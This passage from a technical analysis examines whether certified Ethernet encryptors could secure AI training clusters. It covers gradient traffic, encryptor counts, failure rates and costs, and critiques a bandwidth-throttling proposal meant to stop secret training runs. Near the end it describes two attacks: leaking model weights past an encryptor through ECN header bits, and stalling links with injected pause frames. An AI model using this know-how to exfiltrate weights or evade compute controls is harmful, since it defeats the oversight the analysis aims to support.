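| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 12 Tb/s | 72 (one rack) | 1.6 Tb/s | In full production |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 29–42 Tb/s | 144 (one rack) | About 3.2 Tb/s | Planned for 2027; reported delay to 2028 |
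| Google TPU 8t | Probably 9.6 or 19.2 Tb/s | 9,600 (300 racks) | About 350 or 700 Gb/s | Announced April 2026 |
| Ethernet with Broadcom parts | Depends on the accelerator | Depends on the design | 800 Gb/s per card | Switch chip in volume production |

### Multiplying up to 100,000 accelerators

At 800 Gb/s each, 100,000 accelerators can send 80 Pb/s into the scale-out network and receive 80 Pb/s at the same time. With Vera Rubin hardware, the figure is 160 Pb/s in each direction, and the NVLink networks inside the racks total 1,200 Pb/s. A cluster of this size isn't unusual, since Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin accelerators into a 100-megawatt data center and 100,000 would need about 250 megawatts.

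The fastest switch chips now handle 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports at 800 Gb/s. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 reached production volume in March 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026). Cisco had announced a chip with the same capacity a month earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). Nvidia's Spectrum-6 also handles 102.4 Tb/s.

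Accelerators plug into the first layer of switches, the leaves, and a second layer, the spines, connects the leaves to each other. Training clusters usually give the leaves as much bandwidth toward the spines as toward the accelerators, so that the core doesn't become a bottleneck. Dell describes doing this by reserving half of each leaf's ports for uplinks. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each needs about 1,560 leaves and 780 spines. Its accelerator links have a total capacity of 80 Pb/s, and the cables between leaves and spines add another 80 Pb/s. The same gradients and weights travel over both sets of links, so counting only the accelerator links leaves out half of the network's capacity.

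A cluster can also have more cables than accelerators. Two layers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 accelerators (128 × 64). If builders split each 800 Gb/s connection into four 200 Gb/s links, each going to a separate set of switches, each switch chip has 512 ports and two layers can connect 131,072 accelerators (512 × 256). Google's Virgo network also has two layers and several parallel sets of switches, and its 134,000 chips are close to that limit. For 100,000 accelerators, the edge capacity is still 80 Pb/s, but it is divided among 400,000 links.

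### Storage bandwidth

The storage network needs far less bandwidth. Gupta and Mugazambi say only that storage access for the TPU 8t is ten times faster than in the previous generation. They pair the TPU 8t with Managed Lustre 10T, a storage service presumably named for a bandwidth of 10 TB/s. That is 80 Tb/s, a thousandth of the bandwidth at the scale-out edge.

That is still more than saving a checkpoint requires. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal from the company Lucid Computing for preventing secret training runs, counts about 16 bytes per parameter for everything a conventional training run keeps in memory, including the optimizer state. For a trillion parameters this is 16 TB, and saving all of it within a minute would take 2.1 Tb/s across the cluster. Reading training data takes even less bandwidth, averaging about 100 Gb/s for a 100-petabyte dataset read once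 over three months. A dataset that large would consist mostly of images and video.

In a Vera Rubin cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the ports on the BlueField cards alone have 20 Pb/s of capacity in each direction, thousands of times what the checkpoint needs. Encrypting all of those ports at full speed would take far more encryption capacity than encrypting the few terabits per second that reach the storage system.

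### The traffic of an all-reduce

In ordinary training, the biggest regular load on the scale-out network is usually the exchange of gradients after each step. This operation, called an all-reduce, adds up the gradients from all copies of the model and gives every copy the total.

In the common ring version, N accelerators form a circle, and each cuts its gradients into N equal pieces. Each accelerator sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum along. After N − 1 rounds, every accelerator has the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. If each accelerator starts with an amount of data D, it sends D/N in each of the 2(N − 1) rounds, for a total of

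V = 2 × (N − 1)/N × D

V equals D for two accelerators and 1.998 D for a thousand. Adding machines increases the cluster's total traffic but hardly changes the load on any one link.

Suppose engineers split a trillion-parameter model over 64 accelerators. With 2-byte gradients, the model has 2 TB of gradients, so each accelerator handles 31.25 GB, or 250 Gb. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 1,560 of these groups, and each accelerator runs an all-reduce with its counterparts in all the other groups. In each step, it sends about 500 Gb and receives as much. This takes 0.6 seconds at 800 Gb/s, 5 seconds at 100 Gb/s, and 50 seconds at 10 Gb/s, the speed of the fastest HAIPE encryptor.

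Fully sharded training increases what each accelerator sends from about 2D to about 3D when the weights and gradients have the same precision. Each accelerator gathers the weights once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, then takes part in the summing half of an all-reduce. Each of these three operations sends about D. Nvidia's NVLink switches can reduce the volume by adding the gradients in the switch. Each accelerator then sends its gradients only once, which is roughly half what it sends in an ordinary all-reduce.

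### Hiding the traffic behind computation

A 5-second all-reduce doesn't have to make each step 5 seconds longer. In the backward pass, the training program computes gradients for the last layer of the model first and works back toward the beginning. It can start sending the last layer's gradients while it computes the rest. Only the part of the all-reduce that outlasts the backward pass delays the next step:

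step time = computation + max(0, all-reduce − backward pass)

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) if the model uses all its parameters for every token. If each accelerator performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, about 40% of what a Blackwell chip can do in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 accelerators need 2 seconds to compute a step of 67 million tokens. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of that time. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs 20 seconds for the same step.

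| Scale-out speed per accelerator | All-reduce | Step time, 100,000 accelerators | Step time, 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Tb/s | 0.3 s | 2 s | 20 s |
| 800 Gb/s | 0.6 s | 2 s | 20 s |
| 400 Gb/s | 1.3 s | 2 s | 20 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 5 s | 5.7 s | 20 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 50 s | 51 s | 57 s |

At 100 Gb/s, the larger cluster takes almost three times as long per step, while the smaller one doesn't slow down. At 10 Gb/s, the larger cluster is barely faster than the smaller one, so nine-tenths of its accelerators add almost no speed. Slow links slow large clusters the most because each machine does less of the computation in a step but still has to send the same amount of gradient data. Engineers could give every machine more work by putting more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain number, the model learns less and less from the extra tokens.

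These step times are optimistic. Many training programs process a step as several small batches and add up the gradients locally, so they can't start sending them until the last batch. The smaller cluster would probably have to do this. If none of the all-reduce overlapped with computation, that cluster's step at 100 Gb/s would take 25 seconds, a quarter longer.

The example also shows that most of the installed capacity goes unused. In the 100,000-accelerator cluster, each accelerator sends 500 Gb in a 2-second step, an average of 250 Gb/s on an 800 Gb/s link. In the smaller cluster the average is 25 Gb/s, or 3% of the link. A 25 Gb/s encryptor would still be too slow for the smaller cluster, because the traffic comes in bursts. It would stretch the all-reduce to 20 seconds, well past the end of the backward pass.

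### Expert-parallel traffic

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts together are too big for one accelerator, so engineers spread them over many. Each token's activations must travel to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts, and the results must return. As Gupta and Mugazambi point out, any accelerator may need to exchange data with any other to route a token, whereas an accelerator in a ring all-reduce sends only to its neighbor.

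The volume of this traffic depends on the number of tokens and layers rather than parameters. Suppose a model has 60 layers, picks eight experts per token in each layer and represents a token as 8,192 two-byte numbers. Sending a token's activations to eight experts takes 131 kB. The results come back at the same size, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. Over 60 layers this is about 31 MB per token. With 67 million tokens per step and 100,000 accelerators, each accelerator sends about 170 Gb of expert traffic per step, a third of the gradient traffic in the earlier example.

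Expert traffic is much harder to overlap with computation, though, because a layer can't finish until its experts return their results. The accelerator has to wait unless the program gives it another batch to work on in the meantime. A forward and backward pass through 60 layers requires 240 of these exchanges, which would take 0.2 seconds in total at 800 Gb/s and about 0.014 seconds over Vera Rubin's NVLink. This delay is a large part of why Nvidia connects 72 accelerators with such fast links, and why engineers try to keep a layer's experts inside one rack. When the experts don't fit, some of the traffic has to cross the scale-out network.

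Mixture-of-experts models also leave less computation time to overlap with gradient communication. If the trillion-parameter model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the 2 seconds of computation would shrink to 0.2, but the accelerators would still have to sum a trillion gradients. The all-reduce would then take three times as long as the computation, even at 800 Gb/s. Engineers can compensate by processing more tokens per step, using lower-precision gradients or using fewer accelerators per training run.

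### What happens when bandwidth is cut

Companies that sell networking equipment, and so benefit when customers upgrade, publish large figures for the time lost to slow networks. Dell repeats a claim by Panduit, a cabling company, that accelerators can sit idle up to 50% of the time because of communication delays. Cisco says that its new switch chip improves job completion time by 28%. Neither figure comes from reducing a cluster's bandwidth in controlled steps and timing the result.

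More useful evidence comes from small models trained over slow connections. Lucid Computing's review of such work cites INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained on machines spread across the internet. The machines exchanged updates only occasionally and compressed them, which reduced update traffic about 400-fold. They still used 36–41% of their peak computing power, about the same as the 38–43% that Meta reported for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a conventional cluster. This worked because every group of machines on a fast local network could hold the whole model. A much larger model would have to be split across the slow links, and activations would have to cross them constantly.

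The company Lucid wants to let a data center run existing models while making it uneconomic to train a new one ten times larger. It proposes limiting each 72-accelerator rack to 1 Gb/s of external traffic in each direction, averaged over a minute. The normal scale-out capacity of a GB300 rack is 57,600 times that. Lucid calculates that a rack serving a model to users receives at most about 0.5 Gb/s, so legitimate operators shouldn't notice the limit. A router would also assign every request to a random rack, so a cheater couldn't choose which rack receives their data. Lucid estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model under these conditions would take at least 350 times as many accelerator-hours.

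The estimate comes from this formula, where I is the inefficiency multiple:

I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

A rack with no bandwidth limit processes τ₀ = 12,000 tokens per second. The model's training state is so large that a cheater has to divide the model's layers among S = 16 racks. Each token then crosses the 15 gaps between racks twice, once forward and once backward, and each crossing transfers b = 8 kB, assuming fourfold compression. Each rack is limited to β = 125 MB/s, and the router delivers only a fraction f = 1/16 of messages to a useful rack. Training is therefore about 370 times slower than it would be on racks with no limit.

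Lucid tries to favor the cheater throughout, assuming for example that communication overlaps perfectly with computation, nothing breaks, and the racks can use their slower memory without slowing down. But nobody has tested the design on real hardware, and Lucid produced the estimates with an AI research tool. The baseline speed may also be too high. It implies that a rack can do 720 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. StorageReview's figures for the newer Blackwell Ultra rack give the same total for training in 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's 8-bit training speeds are normally half its 4-bit ones. Lucid probably used a rating for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips half the multiplications, but ordinary training can't take advantage of that. Correcting this would halve every multiple and reduce the minimum to about 185.

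The 350-fold figure is also a poor guide to a cluster with encryptors, because an encryptor doesn't send traffic to random racks. Without random routing, Lucid's minimum falls to about 25-fold. The multiple also shrinks in proportion as the limit rises. A single 100 Gb/s encryptor per rack would allow 100 times as much traffic as Lucid does, so the activations would fit easily.

Lucid leaves gradients out of its minimum because a cheater could synchronize them rarely, but ordinary training synchronizes them at every step. In Lucid's model, each rack has to send 3.3 TB of gradients for every 9.3 seconds of computation. At 100 Gb/s this takes 267 seconds, so training would run about 29 times slower, or 14 times with the corrected baseline. To keep up, each rack would need about 2.9 Tb/s, which is 40 Gb/s per accelerator and 5% of a GB300 rack's scale-out capacity. The trillion-parameter example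 on 100,000 accelerators needs 375 Gb/s per accelerator to finish its all-reduce within the backward pass. This is higher mainly because its steps are much shorter.

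## Counting the encryptors a cluster would need

A planner who knows the speed of a link and of an encryptor can get the number of boxes from one formula:

N = L × E × ⌈S / R⌉

L is the number of links, E is the number of ends of each link that need an encryptor, S is each link's speed in one direction, and R is the encryptor's full-duplex speed through one port. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of encryptors.

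E is normally two, because encryptors work in pairs. Inside a cluster it can be one, if every accelerator's network port has its own encryptor and traffic stays encrypted through all the switches until it reaches the receiving accelerator's encryptor. Each encryptor then encrypts what its accelerator sends and decrypts what its accelerator receives, so the switches need no encryptors. This is the smallest number of encryptors that covers the whole scale-out network at full speed, though the switches might not be able to forward the encrypted traffic properly.

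### 100,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s

A GB300 accelerator has an 800 Gb/s port, so it needs 80 TACLANE-10Gs or eight KG-142s. The table shows totals for 100,000 accelerators and assumes standard 42-unit racks. Viasat's 2017 data sheet lists the KG-142's power draw as 141 watts. General Dynamics gives no wattage for the TACLANE-ASP.

| Device | Boxes | Racks | Power | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
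| TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) | 8 million | 381,000 | 1,680 MW | Certified |
| TACLANE-ES10 | 8 million | 95,000 | 180 MW | Certified |
| Viasat KG-142 | 800,000 | 19,000 | 113 MW | Certified |
| TACLANE-ASP, two ES100 modules | 400,000 | 9,500 | – | No public certificate found |
| TACLANE-ASP, two ES400 modules | 100,000 | 2,400 | – | No public certificate found |
| Viasat next-generation EDE | 50,000 | 1,200 | 3 or 45 MW | In development |

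The TACLANE-10Gs would draw about 1,680 MW, more than any AI data center now in operation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November. Epoch expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and even 1.4 times that figure is less than the encryptors would draw. Their high power use is due more to the TACLANE-10G's 2015 design than to certified encryption. Eight million ES10s would encrypt the same traffic on about a ninth of the power, although installing that many devices would be impractical.

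The KG-142 is the fastest device with a publicly documented certificate, so its row matters most today. Its encryptors would draw 113 MW, a little under half of the roughly 250 MW that a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators would need. Space is a worse problem. A rack of 72 accelerators would need 576 KG-142s, which would fill almost 14 more racks.

Viasat's next encryptors would need about 3 MW if the promised 60% power saving is per box, or 45 MW if it is per bit. A cluster of this size could accommodate either.

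### Encrypting both ends of every link

The count rises if the switches have to handle unencrypted traffic, because every cable then needs an encryptor at each end. In a three-tier network, traffic can cross three layers of cables, which run from the accelerators to the first layer of switches, from the first layer to a second, and from the second to a third. Without oversubscription, meaning that no layer of cables has less capacity than the one below it, each can carry the full 80 Pb/s. Encrypting both ends of all three layers therefore takes six times as many encryptors, or 4.8 million KG-142s drawing 677 MW. The same job would take 600,000 fully loaded ASPs.

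Engineers can avoid the third layer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters and works through the same case of 100,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s. With 51.2 Tb/s switches, three layers can connect only 65,536 accelerators at that speed. The paper's design instead uses the port-splitting method described earlier, giving each accelerator eight 100 Gb/s links, each to a separate network, or plane. This needs only two layers, so the multiplier falls from six to four, and the cluster would need 3.2 million KG-142s.

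Oversubscription also reduces the count. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster for 100,000 accelerators with three network tiers, the third of which has only 1/2.8 of the full bandwidth. If the lower two tiers run at full bandwidth, the multiplier is 2 × (1 + 1 + 1/2.8), or about 4.7, not counting any encryptors on the links between buildings.

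Splitting the ports also affects which encryptor fits best. The KG-142 matches a 100 Gb/s link exactly. An ES400 module is four times as fast as the link. If it can't serve several links at once, the formula rounds up to a whole module per link, which wastes three-quarters of the module's capacity. The cluster would then need 400,000 ASPs instead of 100,000 for one encrypting end per port. A buyer should ask General Dynamics whether a module can serve several links before relying on the 800 Gb/s rating.

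### Five failures an hour

Viasat predicts that a KG-142 will run for 150,000 hours, about 17 years, between failures. With 800,000 boxes, the expected number of failures is

800,000 / 150,000 ≈ 5.3 per hour

or one every 11 minutes. Viasat calculated the 150,000 hours with a standard industry method for a benign indoor environment. Real boxes might do better or worse, and it would take a threefold improvement to get the rate below two an hour.

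Network links fail even without encryptors, though estimates of how often vary widely. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches failed each month. The KG-142's predicted failure rate is 0.49% a month, so adding one to such a link would make it more than nine times as likely to fail. *MCCL* (2026), which describes a communication library for training, cites a more pessimistic calculation in which a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have its first failure within half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. Even at that rate, the cluster's encryptors would fail more than twice as often as its links.

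One failure can stop the whole training job, because every accelerator waits for the slowest at each exchange of gradients. *SHIFT* (2025) describes how losing a single accelerator, network card or cable stalls all the rest. In tests reported in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), Nvidia's standard communication software recovered from short link drops but hung when an outage outlasted the network card's limit on retransmissions. The outage from a failed encryptor would outlast that limit, because a technician has to replace the box.

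After a hang, the job restarts from its last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 accelerators fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. Adding 5.3 encryptor failures an hour to the existing 3.3 would shorten the average interval to about 7 minutes, less than a 10-minute restart. Failures come at random, so the job would make some progress during the longer gaps, but it would spend most of its time restarting. Encryptors would cause about 60% of all interruptions, whereas switches and cables together caused 5.3% on an earlier Meta run with 32,000 accelerators.

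Better software makes the failures much less damaging. Meta's new method restarts only the group of machines that contains the fault, which cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. With the encryptors added, the cluster would lose 3 minutes in every 7, but would still spend somewhat more than half its time on useful training.

The multi-plane design tolerates link failures better still. When one of an accelerator's eight links fails, MRC, the protocol that Araujo and colleagues developed, moves the traffic to the other seven within tens of microseconds. The accelerator loses an eighth of its bandwidth and the job continues. Fast rerouting is important. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a 256,000-node cluster, taking 100 milliseconds to route around a failed access link lengthened the slowest exchanges by 53%,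 and taking 300 milliseconds lengthened them by 260%. So five failures an hour would cripple a conventional cluster, but a multi-plane cluster could tolerate them, provided that MRC still works through the encryptors.

Viasat's remedy is to add a spare encryptor to each group of working encryptors. One spare for every eight encryptors would raise the count to 900,000, and the cluster would also need equipment to switch traffic to the spares.

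### Price and production

Viasat (2025) gives a list price of $166,750 for a 100 Gb/s KG-142 in October 2025. Eight of them cost $1.33 million, far more than the accelerator they would protect, and 800,000 cost $133 billion. No buyer would pay list price for such a large order, and Viasat offers volume discounts. The discounts could probably be large, because Viasat sells the same box limited to 10 Gb/s for $82,230 and charges separately for a software license that raises the speed. But the order would still cost $13 billion after a 90% discount.

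The US Air Force awarded General Dynamics $133,750 for two TACLANE-10G encryptors, or $66,875 each, according to a notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Taclane 10G Cyber Capable Encryptor* (2021). Eight million at that price would cost $535 billion.

Supply would be a problem at any price. Viasat passed 100,000 high-assurance devices of all kinds in January 2025, after more than 25 years in the business, according to its *Major Milestone* (2025). A single cluster would need eight times that many KG-142s. General Dynamics took about seven years to deliver its first 100,000 TACLANE-Micros, which have far lower throughput. By late 2020, US forces had 125,000 in the field, according to a company executive quoted in Janes' *General Dynamics teams with Klas Telecom, DTech Labs on expeditionary networks*. At the Micro's early pace of 14,000 a year, General Dynamics would need seven years to build 100,000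 ASPs and 57 years to build 800,000. A large enough order would pay for new production lines, but each additional encryptor would still need government approval to be sold, and keys from a system designed for much smaller numbers.

### Keys, batteries and inventory

Someone has to load a long-term key into each KG-142 through its fill port and give it a cryptographic ignition key. After that, the encryptors establish working keys with each other and central software can monitor and configure the devices, so routine key changes are not the main burden. Viasat now lists the KG-142 as compatible with the government's newer electronic key-management system, which should further reduce the manual work.

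Physical work is harder to automate. Viasat allows 15 minutes to remove and replace a unit. At that speed, installing 800,000 would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year, not counting cabling and key loading. Each box also contains a lithium AA battery that lasts about two years, so technicians would have to change roughly 1,100 batteries a day, in addition to replacing about 130 failed encryptors. A few dozen people on each shift could probably keep up, and their wages would be negligible compared with the price of the equipment.

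Accounting for the encryptors is harder, because each KG-142 is a Controlled Cryptographic Item. A full annual inventory is feasible, since checking each serial number for one minute would take about 13,000 hours, or six or seven people working for a year. Errors in the records are a bigger problem, because even 99.99% accuracy would leave 80 encryptors unaccounted for, and a security office would have to treat each one as a possible loss.

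The lighter rules for some Secret-level equipment wouldn't help. NATO's *TACLANE FLEX (KG 175F)* marks most of the TACLANE range as controlled items. The exception is the TACLANE-C175N, which General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-C175N CHVP Encryptor* (2022) advertises for its "less restrictive handling requirements". That model runs at 100 Mb/s, so each accelerator would need 8,000 of them.

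### Buying less bandwidth

These counts assume every port must be able to run at full speed. Training often uses much less, so a planner could slow the network and buy fewer encryptors. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 accelerators, each accelerator needs 375 Gb/s to finish exchanging gradients before the backward pass ends. Four KG-142s per accelerator would supply that, halving the count to 400,000.

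With one KG-142 per accelerator, the cluster needs 100,000 boxes, which draw 14 MW and cost $16.7 billion at list price, but each training step takes 5.7 seconds instead of 2. This saves money on encryptors but wastes nearly two-thirds of the accelerators' time. The order would still equal everything Viasat's encryption business delivered in its first 25 years. TACLANE-10Gs remain impractical even at this speed, because the cluster would need a million of them, drawing 210 MW.

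Newer Vera Rubin accelerators, however, have 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth each, so running them at full speed doubles every figure in the table. A cluster would then need one of Viasat's next encryptors for each accelerator, instead of one for every two.

A government could equip a small cluster with KG-142s, though it would be extravagant. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each would need 8,000 of them. They would draw 1.1 MW, fill 190 racks beside 14 racks of accelerators, and cost $1.3 billion at list price. One would fail about every 19 hours, and a 10-minute restart each time would waste less than 1% of the run. A thousand ASPs would do the same job in 24 racks, once the NSA certifies the ES400.

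Slowing the network also delays training much less on a small cluster. On 1,000 accelerators, the same training step takes 200 seconds of computation, and exchanging the gradients at 100 Gb/s adds at most 5 seconds. One KG-142 per accelerator would therefore be enough. The 1,000 boxes would have a list price of $167 million in total, draw 141 kW, and fit in 24 racks. One would fail about every six days.

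That holds only if little besides gradients crosses the encrypted links. With the 60-layer mixture-of-experts model described earlier, each of the 1,000 accelerators would handle 100 times as many tokens as in the larger cluster and send about 17,000 Gb of expert traffic per step, which would take 170 seconds at 100 Gb/s. Engineers would have to either keep each layer's experts inside one rack, where the traffic can use NVLink without passing through an encryptor, or buy several KG-142s for each accelerator.

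## Checking whether training traffic survives the encryptor

Viasat and General Dynamics Mission Systems sell their Ethernet encryptors for jobs such as backup, database replication and joining data centers. Training traffic is harder to handle because it comes in bursts, suffers badly from packet loss and may flow between any two of 100,000 machines. An encryptor with a high enough rated speed can therefore still stall a training run. The checks below start with those that need only a data sheet.

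### InfiniBand, NVLink and the KG-540

The TACLANE-10G takes IP packets and, with an optional software feature, other Ethernet traffic. The KG-142 and the General Dynamics Mission Systems ES modules take Ethernet frames. None of them can connect to an accelerator's NVLink or InfiniBand cable, so they can't encrypt the scale-up network in an Nvidia rack, however fast they are.

RDMA traffic can pass through the encryptor if the cluster uses RoCEv2 (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which carries RDMA messages inside ordinary IP packets and Ethernet frames. A cluster with an InfiniBand scale-out network would have to convert its traffic to Ethernet before encrypting it.

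One certified family does have InfiniBand ports. General Dynamics' *New encryptors can secure and store classified files* (2013) announced that the NSA had certified the KG-540A, for aircraft, and the KG-540B, for ground data centers. The larger KG-540B has four InfiniBand ports on each side and a throughput of 32 Gb/s, according to General Dynamics' *ProtecD@R High Speed Encryptor (KG-540B)* (2015). The company still listed it on its website in 2026.

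The KG-540B, though, protects stored data, not the link between two machines. Servers connect to its red side and disk arrays to its black side. When a server writes a file, the KG-540B encrypts it and an array stores the ciphertext. When the server reads the file back, the same KG-540B decrypts it. The black side has no second encryptor, so an accelerator there would receive data it couldn't read.

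In principle, the KG-540B could protect checkpoints on an InfiniBand storage network. General Dynamics labels its 32 Gb/s throughput as aggregate, which would normally mean 16 Gb/s in each direction. But according to the 2013 announcement, the device can encrypt and store 25 gigabytes in under 6 seconds, which requires about 33 Gb/s in one direction, so "aggregate" probably means the sum of the four ports. At that speed, saving a 16-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 67 minutes. Saving it in one minute would take 67 devices, each four rack units high.

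### Added bytes

Every encrypted packet is longer than the original. Hopps (2023), in *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, counts 54 extra bytes for an IPsec tunnel with AES-GCM: 20 for the new IP header, 18 for IPsec's own fields and 16 for the check value. A HAIPE tunnel should add about as much, plus 20 bytes if the outer header is IPv6. MACsec adds a tag of up to 16 bytes and a 16-byte check value, for a total of up to 32 bytes.

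| Payload | MACsec, 32 bytes | IPsec tunnel, 54 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 1,024 bytes | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 256 bytes | 12.5% | 21% |

Bulk transfers such as gradients travel in large packets, typically with payloads of 4,096 bytes, so they lose only about 1% of bandwidth to the bytes the encryptor adds. Workloads with many small messages lose much more. The KG-142 also has a tunnel mode that hides the red network's addresses. This mode must add more bytes for a second set of addresses, but Viasat doesn't say how many.

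Published throughput tests can hide this overhead. Miercom (2024), which the encryptor maker Thales commissioned, measured a commercial encryptor at 99.8% of the available capacity and attributed the missing 0.2% to encryption. But a 16-byte check value alone takes up about 1% of a full 1,518-byte frame. The firewalls in the test limited the speed, which probably left enough spare capacity on the link for the extra bytes. Beyond Semiconductor's *Xiphra Core Encryptor 10G* reports throughput measured on the encrypted side, which counts the added bytes as customer data.

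The extra length causes more trouble when a packet is already as long as the network allows. If both sides have a limit of 9,000 bytes, a full-size red packet becomes 9,054 bytes in the tunnel, and the encryptor has to split it in two or discard it. Small test messages still get through, so the link looks healthy until somebody starts a large transfer. Lowering the limit on the red side or raising it on the black side fixes the problem.

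### Hiding the traffic pattern

Encryption alone doesn't hide the timing and size of transfers. The older defense, which Kent included in the IPsec standard, pads packets and adds dummy ones so that the stream always looks the same. This wastes a lot of bandwidth with mixed traffic. In Hopps's tables, padding a 256-byte packet to fill a 1,500-byte one adds 1,190 bytes, or 465%.

Hopps's method instead packs several packets, or pieces of them, into each fixed-size packet. The overhead falls to 4% when the fixed size is 1,500 bytes and 0.65% when it is 9,000 bytes, whatever the size of the original packets.

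The encryptor still has to send at a constant rate, which uses much more extra bandwidth in a training cluster. In the earlier example, each accelerator averages 250 Gb/s on an 800 Gb/s link. To hide the accelerator's bursts without slowing them, the encryptor would have to send 800 Gb/s continuously, which would overload a network with less capacity in its upper layers than in its lower ones.

Hiding which accelerators communicate with each other is harder still. An accelerator with a constant-rate tunnel to each of 99,999 others could give each tunnel only 8 Mb/s. Sending 500 Gb of gradients to one neighbor would then take about 17 hours. This kind of traffic hiding is practical between two buildings, which need only one tunnel, but not between the accelerators of a large cluster.

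### Pause frames

RoCEv2 works well only if the network drops almost no packets. According to IEEE, it depends on priority flow control to avoid wasteful retransmissions. When a switch's buffer for one class of traffic is nearly full, the switch sends a pause frame to the neighbor that is filling it, and the neighbor stops sending that class for a set time. If the neighbor's own buffers then fill, it pauses the next device back, and so on toward the source.

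Switches never forward pause frames, so an encryptor in the middle of a link must respond to them and send its own. *Incorporating MACSec into PFC Headroom Calculation* (Congdon, Lv and colleagues, 2021) explains that an EDE device should obey a pause frame from the black side, hold incoming traffic in its own buffers, and send a new pause frame out of its red port when those buffers fill up. Some early MACsec chips encrypted everything on the cable, including pause frames, which caused faults with other makers' equipment.

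The data sheets for the KG-142 and the TACLANE-ES10 don't mention priority flow control. A buyer should ask about it before ordering, because an encryptor that ignores pause frames will keep sending into a full buffer and lose data in every burst.

The encryptor also needs enough memory for the data that keeps arriving after it asks for a pause. The amount is roughly the link's speed multiplied by the round-trip time. *Priority-based Flow Control* (Seaman, 2024) compares a 100-meter cable with a 60-kilometer link between data centers. At 100 Gb/s, the cable's round trip of about 1 microsecond requires 12.5 kilobytes, while the long link requires 7.5 megabytes. With an encryptor at each end of the long link, each encryptor needs the 7.5 megabytes, and the local switch needs only enough buffer for the short cable to its encryptor.

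Too many pauses can also cause blocked queues, spreading congestion and even deadlock (Congdon, 2022). If an engineer puts a 100 Gb/s encryptor behind an 800 Gb/s port, the encryptor spends most of each burst pausing the switch. When the switch's buffers fill, the switch pauses machines whose traffic isn't going to the encryptor, which can delay a whole group of racks.

Pause frames usually cross the black link unencrypted, so an attacker with access to the link can stop the cluster by inserting a small amount of traffic. One frame can request a pause of up to 65,535 units of 512 bits, which lasts 336 microseconds at 100 Gb/s. About 3,000 such frames a second, or 2 Mb/s of traffic, can keep the link paused. An attacker with that access could also cut the fiber, but Seaman points out that interference of this kind can be harder to detect than a failed link.

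IEEE's *P802.1Qdt*, a project to let devices encrypt pause frames and calculate their buffers automatically, calls the current standard "inconsistent and incomplete" on using pause frames with encryption. In March 2026, the group considered 40% of its draft stable and expected to submit it for final approval in March 2029. Until then, two makers can both follow the standard and still build devices that don't work together.

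### Congestion marks

A well-run RoCEv2 network pauses traffic only as a last resort and is set up to slow the sender earlier. When a queue starts to grow, the switch marks the packet by setting the two Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) bits in its IP header. The receiver detects the mark and sends a notification packet to the sender, which reduces its rate.

In a HAIPE tunnel, black routers can put congestion marks only on the outer IP header. The IETF's *Guidelines for Adding Congestion Notification to Protocols that Encapsulate IP* warns that these marks never reach their destination unless the device at the end of the tunnel passes them on. In a HAIPE network, passing them on means letting information from the black side into the red side.

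The rules have long allowed this exception. Elmasry, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *ECN-Based MBAC algorithm for use over HAIPE*, used marks from black routers to control how much traffic a red network admitted, and tested the method on hardware. The method complied with version 3.1 of the HAIPE specification, which prohibited passing other information from black to red. Viasat's *KG-250XS* (2025) lists a bypass for the header byte that contains the two ECN bits. The General Dynamics Mission Systems page for the TACLANE-10G lists no such feature, so a buyer would have to ask whether the device supports it.

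Security officers have a good reason to leave the bypass off, since the ECN bits can serve as a covert channel. Hopps recommends disabling ECN by default for this reason. *Method for Network Communication Past Encryption Devices*, a patent from work funded by the US Defense Department, describes adapters that deliberately send messages past an encryptor in the header fields it leaves readable.

This channel can carry a lot of data even though it uses only two bits per packet. An 800 Gb/s link full of 4,200-byte frames carries 24 million of them a second. If the encryptor copies both bits outward, a compromised server could leak up to 48 Mb/s to someone watching the fiber, enough to send 2 terabytes of weights in about four days. An encryptor could close the outward channel by giving every outgoing packet the same ECN value and passing congestion marks only inward, so a buyer who needs ECN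 should ask for that setting.

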